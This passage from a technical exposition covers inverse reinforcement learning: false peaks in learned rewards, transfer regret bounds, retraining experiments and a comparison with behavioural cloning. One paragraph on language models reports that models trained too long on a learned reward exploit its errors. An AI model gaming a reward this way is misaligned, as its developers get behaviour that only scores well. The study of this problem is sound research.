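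The same selection does little damage in the original environment because the fitting loop plans with the current reward on every pass. If the inferred value of X had been 9 before the door was added, the learner's policy would have gone through X, unlike the demonstrations, and the next update would have lowered the value. The updates lower such overestimates until they no longer mislead a planner in the old corridor. They don't correct overestimates too small to make the old detour worthwhile, such as the 4 at X. In the new building, the planner runs the same search with no demonstrations to correct the result.

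### False peaks and flat regions

The inferred reward has a false peak at X, meaning that it is higher there than nearby although the true reward is not. The robot will go up to 4 steps out of its way to reach a false peak with a value of 4, and it would go further for a larger value.

In a flat region, the inferred reward is the same everywhere, even where the true reward varies, so it gives the agent no guidance. If the learner had left X at zero, the route through X would have an inferred return of 4 after the door was installed, and the robot would take the direct route. The error at X would still be 100, slightly smaller than before, but it would do no harm because X would have no inferred reward to offset the extra steps.

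A region where the inferred reward is flat becomes dangerous when it lies on the agent's way to something else. If a different door made the route through X one step shorter than the direct route, a robot that assigned X a value of zero would expect a total reward of 7 through X and 6 by the direct route. It would go through X and actually get −93, because X's true value is −100.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) simulates this problem in an environment called Lavaland, where an engineer writes the reward instead of inferring it from behaviour. The engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map has no lava, so the written reward doesn't mention it. On a test map with lava between the robot and the target, a planner that takes the reward literally sends the robot straight through the lava, because the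 shortest path crosses it and the reward includes no penalty for that. The inferred reward that left flower beds at zero would fail in the same way.

A flat region in the inferred reward can also leave the agent with no basis for choosing among the remaining outcomes when its usual goal is out of reach. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives an example with three actions that lead to three different states, of which the first is best and the second is far worse than the third. A learner that watches an expert choose the first action can infer a reward of 1 for the first state and 0 for the other two, which explains the expert's choice perfectly. If the dynamics change so that the first action leads to the second state, all three actions look equally good. Two of them now lead to the worst state, so an agent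 that breaks the tie at random ends up there two times in three.

A learned reward is rarely exactly flat, because a neural network returns slightly different numbers for neighbouring states. A planner that always takes the maximum will follow a difference of 0.001 as readily as one of 10 if nothing larger outweighs it. Small differences can therefore steer the robot even in a region that looks flat on a plot, in directions that depend on chance details of training.

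An engineer can look for false peaks by running the planner in the new environment and checking whether the robot heads somewhere the demonstrators never went. This check is less useful for finding missing penalties, because the robot's destination looks right and only its path is wrong.

### When extrapolation is safe

Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for a learned reward to be good enough to beat the demonstrator. Their method, D-REX, trains a copy of the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of noise to it, and learns a reward that ranks the noisier trips below the cleaner ones. The theorem applies to any reward that is a weighted sum of features with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let J(D) be the demonstrator's average true return and e_max the largest error, in either direction, in any state. The learned policy is certain to do better than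 the demonstrator if

J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2e_max / (1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the learned policy and the best one. The regret bound derived above implies that this term is unnecessary when the planner fully maximizes the inferred reward. In that case, E(π̂) and E(π*) are each at most e_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the regret is at most 2e_max/(1 − γ).

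With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2, so the guarantee applies to demonstrators who fall short of optimal by more than 2. If the largest error is 0.5, they have to fall short by more than 100. The condition can never hold for an optimal demonstrator, because no policy can do better.

According to the appendix, the proof does not require the demonstrator and the learner to face the same dynamics. The theorem is therefore relevant to changed environments, but its assumption is hard to verify there. Because e_max covers all states, including those the demonstrator never visited, a good fit to the data cannot bound it. A large error in a single cell is enough to void the guarantee, even if no sensible policy would go near that cell.

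*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on the error in every state with a condition on coverage. The learner has expert demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary recordings, without rewards, from the target environment. The expert follows a maximum-entropy model, and a convention fixes the otherwise arbitrary part of the reward, for example by assigning a known value to one action in every state. The main condition is that every state-action pair the best target policy visits also occurs in the source demonstrations, and that the ratio of its frequency under that policy to its frequency in the demonstrations stays below some finite number. That number multiplies the part of the error bound that comes from the demonstrations.

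Under these conditions, the regret shrinks as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate is slow. The theorem bounds the squared error of the target values by a quantity inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, and it bounds the regret by the square root of that quantity. Halving the bound on regret therefore takes 16 times as much data from both environments.

The corridor is consistent with this result, even though the demonstrations completely cover the best route after the door goes in, which is the direct one. The regret theorem in Hao and colleagues assumes that the target policy takes every action in every state with at least some minimum probability. Such a policy sometimes enters X, so demonstrations must include X to satisfy the coverage condition. As the target policy becomes less random, the minimum probability shrinks and the bound grows without limit. Covering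 the best route is therefore not enough for a planner that always chooses the option with the highest estimated reward, unless something else rules out overestimates elsewhere.

Hao and colleagues tested the theory in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment options. The target environment had altered clinical dynamics, but the changes preserved the support, so the test concerns sampling error and not missing states. They compared the obvious procedure, which infers a reward from the source data and then plans with it as if it were correct, with a coupled method that solves inference and planning together. The coupling keeps small errors in fitting the source data from passing directly into the target reward.

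With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the two-step procedure's estimated action values had a mean squared error of 5.4 when weighted by how often each state and action occurred in the target data. For the actions its own policy selected, with all states counted equally, the error was 82.7, compared with 6.7 for the coupled method. The larger error on selected actions is consistent with a selection effect, although part of the gap between 5.4 and 82.7 comes from giving rare states equal weight. Behaviour differed little, with a regret of 0.171 for the two-step procedure and 0.168 for the coupled one. When the support is unchanged, a planner's estimate of its own performance can therefore be badly wrong even if the actions it chooses are almost right.

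More demonstrations cannot fix every error. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the loss under new dynamics that does not require the source data to cover the target's occupancy. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from components of the reward that affect behaviour under the new dynamics but under none of the dynamics in which the expert gave demonstrations, so adding more of the same demonstrations does not reduce it. An error at X belongs to the first part if a noisy operator can enter X, though it shrinks slowly because visits are rare, and to the second if a wall sealed X off until the builder put in the door.

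## Experiments that retrain agents on learned rewards

The regret in the corridor example was easy to calculate because the example specified the true value of cell X. Experimenters can create the same situation in a simulator by choosing a task whose true reward they know, hiding that reward from the learner and using it only to score the result.

### The retraining test

To test a learned reward, experimenters freeze it, use it to train a new policy from random initial parameters, and measure how well that policy performs the true task. They can do this in the demonstration environment to see whether the reward works at all, or in a changed environment to see whether it transfers.

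These experiments train a new policy because many IRL methods already return a policy along with the reward, and that policy can be good even if the reward is not. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls the policy trained alongside the reward the sampler, and the policy trained afterwards the relearner. The reward is still changing while the sampler trains, so later updates correct the overestimates the sampler finds. The relearner gets only the final reward, and early in its training it tries behaviour that the sampler abandoned long before. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward works only for its own sampler, the method has really learned a policy and used the reward as a training aid.

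Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that an agent retrained on a learned reward can behave badly even if the reward is good, because the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed to optimize it. One control is to train another policy on the true reward, in the same environment and for the same amount of time. Another is to keep training the retrained policy on the learned reward, held fixed. If the policy then reaches the goal, the reward was highest in the right place and the policy was slow to find it.

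### New starting points and goals

The usual baseline in these experiments is adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017. AIRL trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from those of the current policy. The classifier's estimate that a step came from the demonstrator has the form

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)], with f = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where r and h are neural networks. The policy's reward for the step is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Averaged over actions, the second term is the entropy bonus from the maximum-entropy objective, so AIRL is a way to run the maximum-entropy loop with neural networks. The function h is a potential. Its purpose is to absorb any potential shaping, so that the experimenter can discard it and carry only r to the new environment.

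*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang et al., 2023) attributes poor transfer to the maximum-entropy objective itself. Rewards learned with this objective distinguish expert from non-expert behaviour, but they give no direction to an agent that starts far from any demonstrated path.

Their own method judges a reward by the policy it produces, using two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy with parameters θ on the current reward, which has parameters ψ:

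θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the expected return under the reward r_ψ)

The outer loop measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's:

L(ψ) = average of [π_θ′(s) − a]² over the demonstrated pairs (s, a)

It then adjusts ψ to reduce L. Since ψ affects L only through θ′, the gradient is dL/dθ′ × dθ′/dψ, and the program computes the second factor by differentiating through the policy update. The outer loop therefore raises a state's reward if a higher reward there would have moved the policy's actions closer to the expert's.

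L is the behavioural cloning loss, hence the "BC" in the name, but here it trains the reward, while reinforcement learning trains the policy. The policy update uses trips in which the agent was exploring, so rewards far from the demonstrated paths also affect L. This gives the outer loop a training signal for correcting those rewards.

The simplest test has a point moving on a plane towards a goal in the centre. The learner sees four demonstrations of five steps each, one from each corner. New policies then train for 5 million steps on the frozen reward, either from the old starting area or from one that does not overlap with it. The scores are squared distances from the goal at the end of a trip, averaged over three training runs:

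| Method that learned the reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

All five methods learn a neural-network reward that depends only on the state. The last four use variants of the maximum-entropy objective. Of these, the exact version uses brute-force calculation over a grid, while the others use estimates from samples. The exact version's score of 0.36 suggests that better estimation alone would not make the reward transfer.

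Plots of the rewards explain the pattern. The BC-IRL reward rises smoothly towards the goal from every direction. The AIRL reward is high along the four demonstrated paths, which form an X, and uniformly low between them, so a policy that starts between the paths gets almost the same reward wherever it moves.

The AIRL reward nevertheless has its maximum close to the goal. When Szot and colleagues trained the new policy for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, its score fell from 0.53 to 0.08, which is as good as the score from the old starts. The problem was therefore a flat region in the reward rather than a false peak. A planner that could search the whole plane would have gone directly to the goal. More optimization reduced regret here, but it would have increased regret if the reward had a false peak.

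The averages come from only three runs, which differed widely. Szot and colleagues report 0.53 ± 0.78 for AIRL and 0.36 ± 0.62 for exact maximum entropy, and describe the figures after the ± as standard errors. But the standard error of a set of non-negative scores cannot exceed their mean, so these are probably standard deviations. Two runs that ended at 0.08 and one that ended at 1.43 would give the AIRL figures. On that reading, AIRL's reward usually worked from the new starts but occasionally failed badly.

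BC-IRL's advantage also shrinks in a harder version of the task, with an obstacle in front of the goal and episodes of 50 steps. Its sampler scored 0.08, but new policies trained on its reward scored 0.62 from the old starts and 0.79 from new ones. Exact maximum entropy was only slightly worse from the new starts, at 0.83. Szot and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the first experiment. The scores support this for the comparison with AIRL, which scored 1.42, but hardly for the one with exact maximum entropy.

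The larger test uses a simulated Fetch robot arm with seven joints, which has 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal. The 100 demonstrations have goals inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the test goals come from larger cubes. The table gives success rates, with cloning and AIRL's original policy for comparison:

| Side of the goal cube | Volume compared with training | BC-IRL reward, new policy | AIRL reward, new policy | AIRL's original policy | Cloned policy |
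|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 2 times | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 8 times | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 21 times | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

In the hardest setting, policies trained on the BC-IRL reward succeed more than twice as often as cloned ones, while those trained on the AIRL reward do no better than cloning. In the middle row, even the AIRL reward does far better than both policies that kept their old parameters. The AIRL reward transferred well up to some distance from the demonstrations, but beyond that its performance dropped sharply. The new policies also practised on the new goals by trial and error, which the cloned policy could not do, so the comparison measures the combined effect of having a reward and being able to train on the new goals with it.

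The number of demonstrations made little difference. With 5 demonstrations instead of 100, success in the hardest setting was 69 per cent for BC-IRL and 42 per cent for AIRL, both within the variation between runs. More demonstrations with the small cube add little information about the large one.

In a variant reported in the appendix, whose test goals exclude the training region, new policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded on every goal in the smallest cube, while AIRL's own policy, fine-tuned on the same reward, succeeded on 5 per cent of them. Because the reward was the same, the difference must come from the policy that optimization started from.

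### Why a reward can fail where it was learned

Guided cost learning's sampler reached the goal exactly, but a new policy trained on the final reward, in the same environment and from the same starts, ended up further from the goal than any other policy in the point-mass table. Since the environment did not change, the fault must lie in how the method produced the reward.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) traces such failures to a shortcut in modern methods. The classical loop computes a new policy from scratch after each reward update, so a reward that a new policy could exploit gets corrected before the loop ends. Full retraining takes a lot of compute with neural networks, so AIRL and similar methods only improve the existing policy slightly after each update. They never check the final reward by training a new policy on it from scratch.

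They also identify a second weakness, which the classical methods share. The training objective is the difference between the expert's return and the learner's, and potential shaping does not change that difference. The objective therefore does not favour a reward that guides the agent at every step over an equivalent one that is given only at the end, although the second can take far longer to optimize.

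Sapora and colleagues experimented with simulated walking robots, using 100 expert trajectories per robot. They retrained policies in the original environment on the reward learned by a standard adversarial method. The four-legged Ant ended with a negative score. The Hopper, Walker and Humanoid stopped improving well short of the expert's performance, and the researchers suspect that no amount of further training would have helped.

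To address the first weakness, they made three changes to the training procedure, which together they call IRL++:

- The reward learner keeps the trips of all earlier policies and trains on the whole collection, so that it does not forget why it once marked a state down.
- Five reward networks learn from five different policies, and the agent optimizes their average.
- From time to time, the program resets a policy to random parameters, often at first and less often later. Each reset makes the reward train a beginner again.

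New policies trained on the resulting rewards did much better, though the Walker and the Ant learned slowly. To address the second weakness, Sapora and colleagues search for a potential function that speeds up learning. In each of 300 generations, they train a policy with each of 64 random variations of the potential for part of the usual time, then shift the potential towards the variations whose learning curves rose fastest. This takes 19,200 shortened training runs, so it is practical only with a fast simulator. With the added potential, the Ant scored thousands of points more than with the standard method's reward.

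Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so any improvement from the added potential must come from easier search. The gains from IRL++ are harder to interpret. Averaging five networks can remove false peaks and wider training data can fill in flat regions, but the retraining scores do not separate the two effects.

McKinney and colleagues provide clearer evidence of false peaks, although their rewards are learned from preferences rather than demonstrations. For each pair of short clips of behaviour, a program with access to the true reward chooses the one it prefers, with some random error. The learner then fits a reward under which the preferred clip usually has the higher total.

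In their first experiment, McKinney and colleagues used a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and learned every reward from 2,000 comparisons. They varied how long the sampler practised in total while the clips were being collected, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Samplers that practised longer performed better, but the relearners trained on the resulting rewards performed worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a well-practised sampler produces mostly good running, so the comparisons contain little information about the clumsy movements with which every new policy begins. In a small grid world, longer practice did not harm the relearners.

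The second experiment uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells, which a wall with a narrow gap divides into an inside room and an outside room. The true reward favours staying inside. The sampler soon learns to stay there and, as a result, few of the clips show the outside room. A single reward network then often assigns some outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell. Some relearners go to those cells and end with a true return near zero, while others do better than their samplers.

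McKinney and colleagues computed the relearners' policies for this grid by solving the planning problem directly, so slow learning cannot explain the failures. The planner reaches false peaks in the learned reward because it optimizes well. These peaks arose even though the environment had not changed. The sampler had stopped going outside, so no update corrected the errors there, as we would expect from Sapora and colleagues' account of the shortcut.

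Averaging five networks removed the failures, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. If five networks make independent errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Inside the room, the networks roughly agree because they all learn from the same clips, so averaging changes little. Outside, it shrinks the peaks enough that they no longer exceed the rewards inside. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five networks share, such as a missing penalty for an object that appears in no clip.

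### Wrong rewards that train good policies

A learned reward can also be plainly wrong and still pass the retraining test. Michaud and colleagues studied rewards learned under unusually favourable conditions. They recorded an expert policy, labelled each step with its true reward and trained a network to predict the labels. Errors in their networks therefore come from how the network generalizes beyond the expert's trips, not from a wrong model of the demonstrator or the ambiguity of IRL.

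In one grid world, a goal block appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers the block. The reward network instead learned to return 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in the next image, and 1 otherwise. The two rules agree on the expert's demonstrations, because the block disappears from view only when the agent stands on it. Michaud and colleagues confirmed that the network had learned the wrong rule by testing it on images they made by hand. It returned about 1 when the image had no goal block, and a large negative number when the image had many, even though the agent had just reached one of them.

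They then put a goal in both corners. The learned reward was now wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Policies trained on it still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward. When the agent covers one of the two goals, one block is visible instead of two, which raises the learned reward slightly. This small increase was enough to keep the same behaviour best under both rewards.

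This kind of luck depends on what the next environment contains. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of zero. They did not build this environment, but the result follows from the rule they had confirmed.

Their Atari experiments gave a less tidy picture. In the game Seaquest, the network predicted rewards mainly from the score display, whose digits change at the moment the player scores. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the position of the ball. Michaud and colleagues then trained policies with and without the score on screen, always using rewards learned with it:

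| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but the policy trained on it did not fall further behind one trained on the true reward. Even in the unchanged environment, policies trained on the two learned rewards earned less than half of the achievable score. The table gives no ranges for its figures, so the difference between 41 and 58 per cent may be noise. It does show that inspecting a reward, or measuring how much its outputs shift, is a poor guide to how well the policy will do. In Breakout, the network with the more sensible rule transferred no better than the one that read the score.

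### Disabled legs and moved walls

The tests so far changed where the agent starts, where it has to go or what it sees. Earlier work had already found that learned rewards could still work after changes to the agent's body or the layout of its surroundings. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant running forwards, then disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on this reward. The ordinary ant can move sideways, but the disabled one has to turn and find a different gait. In a second test, a point moves through a maze to a goal. The opening in the maze's wall is on the left in the demonstrations and on the right in the test.

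Their method, EAIRL, adds a quantity called empowerment to AIRL. The empowerment of a state is the largest mutual information between the agent's action and the next state:

Φ(s) = max over action distributions of I(a; s′ | s)

It is high where different actions lead to recognizably different results and low where the agent is stuck. EAIRL uses Φ as the potential in place of AIRL's unrestricted h, and also pushes the policy towards states with high empowerment. This keeps the policy from settling on a narrow imitation of the expert's trips while the reward is still being learned. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

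| Reward used to train the new policy | Maze | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.0 | 433 |
| EAIRL (state and action) | −7.0 | 348 |
| AIRL (state only) | −8.1 | 176 |
| AIRL (state and action) | −19.3 | 46 |

The disabled ant trained on the EAIRL reward scored 80 per cent as much as one trained on the true reward. Even with the state-only AIRL reward, the point mass got through the moved opening with only a modest loss in score. These results show real transfer, because the demonstrated behaviour was useless in both new environments. A policy that copied the expert's actions would presumably have steered the point mass into the wall, though Qureshi and colleagues did not test cloning in either environment.

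The two versions of AIRL show that performance in the original environment can be misleading. When the task was to imitate an expert with an ordinary ant, the policy from the state-action version scored 646 and the one from the state-only version scored 271. When the ant had disabled legs, the state-only version scored higher. A reward for state-action pairs can reflect what an action achieved under the old dynamics. A state-only reward can't do this, but it can't penalize violent movements either. Qureshi and colleagues give that as the reason the state-only ant sometimes flipped over and got only 41 per cent of the true-reward score. The state-action version of AIRL was their own adaptation, so a better-tuned one might have done better.

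Both tasks also suit transfer because running forwards and reaching a marked goal are still the right things to do after the change, and demonstrations cover both well. Neither new environment contains a hazard like the stairwell at X, which is harmful, newly convenient and absent from the demonstrations. The results therefore show that a learned reward can remain useful after the demonstrated behaviour stops working, but they do not test what happens when the new environment contains such a hazard.

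Sapora and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2024 with more variation. In one set of tests, the robot took a random action 5 per cent of the time. In the other, they drew ten new bodies per robot, with different limb lengths and joint ranges. Agents trained on the IRL++ rewards outperformed cloning in both sets, and adding the learned potential improved results further. Cloning's performance fell most with the new bodies. The potential was learned only from the original bodies, so it transferred to the new ones, as the rewards did.

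### Objects that no demonstration contained

A reward trained on a few household objects provides no basis for valuing a new one, just as the campus robot's reward provided none for flower beds. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward unchanged and translates the new situation into one the reward covers. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to pack a paintbrush in a bag for an art class. The next bag needs modelling clay, which was not in the demonstrations.

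GIFT first learns a reward by maximum-entropy IRL, as a weighted sum of features such as the distance from the gripper to each object. It then gives a language model, GPT-4o, the demonstrations next to trajectories from an ordinary planner in the same scenes, and asks for the intention that explains the difference, for example "pack art supplies". In a new scene, a second request asks which objects matter for that intention. Relevant objects take the role of the matching training object, so the clay counts as a paintbrush, and the rest count as distractors. Positions and movements stay as they are. If f is this translation and ξ′ a trajectory in the new scene, its reward is

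R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

where R is the original reward, unchanged.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects in total, using different objects for training and testing. For each scene, they took 250 pairs of trajectories and checked whether the frozen reward gave the higher score to the one a person would prefer. They compared GIFT with three other translations: one based on how similar objects look, one on how similar their descriptions are, and one on a language model's judgement without the inferred intention. GIFT improved on the best of these by 20 per cent when packing a backpack or filling a drawer, and by 7 per cent when placing a mug or sweeping up a spill.

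With the other translations, a broomstick and a toothbrush mistakenly went into the art bag, the first because it looks like a paintbrush and the second because its name resembles "paintbrush", while the clay was left out. When the task was to store valuables, a paper ring was treated as equivalent to a diamond ring, but a laptop was not. On a physical Franka arm, with four unfamiliar objects to choose from, GIFT gave the highest reward to packing the clay in one task and to storing a phone in the other.

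This is a weaker test than retraining. The reward only ranks trajectories someone else generated, and the physical experiment had four. A planner that searches thousands of trajectories is much more likely to find one the translated reward overrates. The comparisons also leave out the untranslated reward, so the gains measure the quality of the translation, not how badly the original reward would have done.

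GIFT in effect replaces the initial value or the network's guess with the language model's common sense. On the second campus, it could treat a flower bed as lawn if it had inferred "keep off the plants" from the operator's trips, but would treat the bed as a distractor if it had inferred "stay on the shortest paved route". Amin and colleagues prove that the translation error is small when a new state closely resembles its counterpart and the reward changes smoothly with that resemblance. But the language model also judges the resemblance, and GIFT cannot yet abstain or ask the person when that judgement is uncertain.

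### Language models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same framework to language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the language model. The dynamics append the token to the text. Only the reward is missing, so developers have to learn it from data such as example answers or people's choices between answers.

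This setting avoids some of the difficulties with robots. The learner knows where every untaken action would have led, and the dynamics never change as long as the model writes alone. If a user or a software tool replies partway through, the replies become part of the dynamics and can differ between deployments. Prompts are the starting states, so a new kind of request corresponds to a new depot on the campus. The discount factor can also change. Sun and van der Schaar note that a value of 1 makes a correct answer of 300,000 tokens as good as one of 300, while a lower value favours shorter answers. A developer who lowers it after learning the reward risks the discounting errors in the kiosk example.

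Example answers cover a much smaller share of the possibilities than demonstrations on a campus do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and any set of example answers contains almost none of them. The reward for all other texts depends on how the network generalizes. To run a retraining test, researchers would freeze the reward, restore the model from before any training on it, train that model with the frozen reward on unfamiliar prompts, and have people or an independent checker score the answers.

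Two findings about rewards learned from preferences, both cited by McKinney and colleagues, suggest what such a test should look for. Stiennon and colleagues found that a language model trained for too long on a learned reward begins to exploit the reward's errors. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model was less accurate at predicting which of two answers people would prefer when it gave the answers higher scores. An optimizer moves the language model towards these high-scoring answers, so a test that samples only ordinary answers would overstate how reliable the reward is.

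## Why copying the policy often does less damage

The robot that planned with an inferred reward went into the stairwell at X as soon as a new door made the detour short enough. A robot that had cloned the operator's actions would have stayed on the direct route, because the operator stepped forward in each cell of that route and the door changes neither the cells nor the steps. The clone would have received the full return of 6, with zero regret, while the planner received −96.

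Because of cases like this, people sometimes say that copying fails gracefully. They may mean that a clone does not search for states where its errors are large, that it keeps to actions the demonstrator took, or that it becomes less competent rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal. The claim about search holds up best, and the other two have serious exceptions.

### No search for errors

A planner computes a new policy when the environment changes, and errors in the reward influence the result. A cloned policy is a fixed function from states to action probabilities, so new dynamics change which states it reaches but not what it does in any of them. Its mistakes therefore don't systematically lead it to the states where they do the most harm.

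Suppose the clone picks a wrong direction on 1 per cent of its visits to the cell beside the new door, and one of the three wrong directions leads into X. It then enters X on one trip in 300. If it stays there until a 20-step limit ends the trip, its return is −120, which is 126 less than on the direct route. Even then, the clone loses an average of 0.42 per trip, whereas the planner loses 102 on every trip.

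Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that makes this difference exact. Cloning by maximum likelihood is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL with a particular kind of reward, r(s, a) = β log p(a|s), where p is the cloned policy and β is the weight on the entropy bonus. On the last step of a trip, the highest value a planner can achieve in state s, including the bonus, is

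V(s) = β log Σ exp(r(s, a)/β) = β log Σ p(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities of the actions add up to 1. Since every state is worth zero on the last step, a planner one step earlier has no reason to prefer one next state to another. The same sum gives zero there too, and so on back to the start. The dynamics never enter the calculation, so in any building with the same states and actions the planner returns p, which is the clone.

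Copying therefore amounts to planning with a reward under which every place is equally worth reaching. Ordinary inferred rewards make some places more worth reaching than others, so they can guide a robot through a new building, but errors in them can also lead it to the wrong places. The equivalence holds only with the entropy bonus. Without it, a planner maximizing the total of log p would head for states where p gives one action a probability near 1, because log p for that action is close to zero, and log p is lower elsewhere.

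### Familiar actions in changed places

Sun and van der Schaar write that a learner with only a fixed data set cannot explore behaviour that the demonstrations lack, so it may never improve on the demonstrator. The same restriction keeps a clone away from untested strategies.

But copying the usual actions can still do damage if the new environment changes their results. Suppose X stays walled off, and the builders instead open a stairwell in the middle of the direct route. The safe route then takes 8 steps and has a return of 2. A clone whose only input is its position still takes the usual 4 steps through the stairwell, for a return of 6 − 100 = −94 and a regret of 96.

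The safe route is 4 steps longer, so a planner avoids this stairwell if its inferred reward for entering a stairwell is below −4. If the operator once went 5 steps out of the way to avoid a stairwell in the old building, that demonstration shows that the reward is at most −5. An inferred value of −5 is far from the true −100, but it is low enough to send the robot the safe way round, with no regret. This works only if the inferred reward applies to stairwells in general, not just to one position on the old floor plan.

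A cloned policy may take unfamiliar actions in states that no demonstration covers. Its network still assigns a probability to every action there, but those probabilities are extrapolations, like the values of an inferred reward outside the demonstrated data.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a stronger guarantee, about events instead of actions. Its Bayesian imitator is designed to underestimate the probability of each available action and to use the remaining probability to request more data from the demonstrator. If its cautious estimates are 0.7 for north and 0.2 for east, it requests data one time in ten. The main theorem puts an upper limit on how likely an event can be when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time. This holds even though the imitator starts with no knowledge. The requests quickly become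 rarer.

The environment in this setting never resets, and it can include a builder who installs a door halfway through. An operator who knew about the stairwell would still avoid X after the door was installed, so the theorem also limits the imitator's chance of entering X. An ordinary clone has no such protection, because its training ended before the door existed and it cannot ask the operator what to do.

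### Losing competence

Now suppose the builders close the direct route when they install the door to X, but leave the safe 8-step route open. The clone drives up to the barrier and stays there until the 20-step limit. The planner still prefers X, which has an inferred return of 8, to the safe route.

| Direct route | Best possible return | Clone's return | Clone's regret | Planner's return | Planner's regret |
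|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 6 | 0 | −96 | 102 |
| Closed | 2 | −20 | 22 | −96 | 98 |

When the route is closed, the clone never reaches the goal, while the planner reaches it in 6 steps but does far more damage on the way.

This ranking depends on how bad X is and on how long the clone can stay stuck. If the true value of X is x, the planner's return is 4 + x and its regret is −2 − x, which exceeds the clone's regret of 22 only if x is below −24. If X is a freshly mopped floor with a value of −10, the planner's regret is 8, and the clone does worse. The clone also loses a point for every step it spends at the barrier, so with a limit of more than 96 steps, its regret would be larger than the planner's even with the stairwell at X.

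The clone might also move about at random instead of standing still. Suppose it wanders into X on a fraction p of its trips and never reaches the goal. Its average regret is then 22 + 100p, which is below the planner's 98 as long as p is less than 0.76. Its regret on the trips when it enters X is 122, which is worse than anything the planner does, even though the clone's average is usually better.

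A parcel robot can stand still without doing much harm, but a car at motorway speed or a helicopter in the air cannot, so for these machines losing competence may itself be disastrous. There is ample evidence that cloning loses competence. In the robot-arm tests by Szot and colleagues, for example, the cloned policy succeeded less often as the goal region grew. But the success rate doesn't measure damage, because an arm that stops short and an arm that knocks over a glass both count as failures.

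A clone can also pursue a wrong goal competently. If every recorded trip ended at door 12, a clone that ignores the address label will take the next customer's parcel to door 12 without a wrong turn. Door 12 was at least the right destination for an earlier delivery, whereas a planner optimizing an inferred reward can go somewhere that was never right for any customer.

### How copying errors accumulate

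Copying can go badly wrong even in an unchanged building. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors compound, so that the loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π. Let E be the clone's average rate of wrong actions in the states the demonstrator visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

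C(clone) ≤ C(demonstrator) + T²E

If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, the clone follows the demonstrator's path until its first wrong action. Adding up the error rates of all T steps gives a chance of at most TE that the clone takes at least one wrong action. That action may lead to a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case the clone then loses 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in total. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of at most T²E.

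With T = 100 and E = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10. With E = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because no policy can cost more than 100. Picking the right action 99 per cent of the time therefore does not, on its own, guarantee anything about a clone's performance on a 100-step trip, even though that accuracy would look excellent on a test set.

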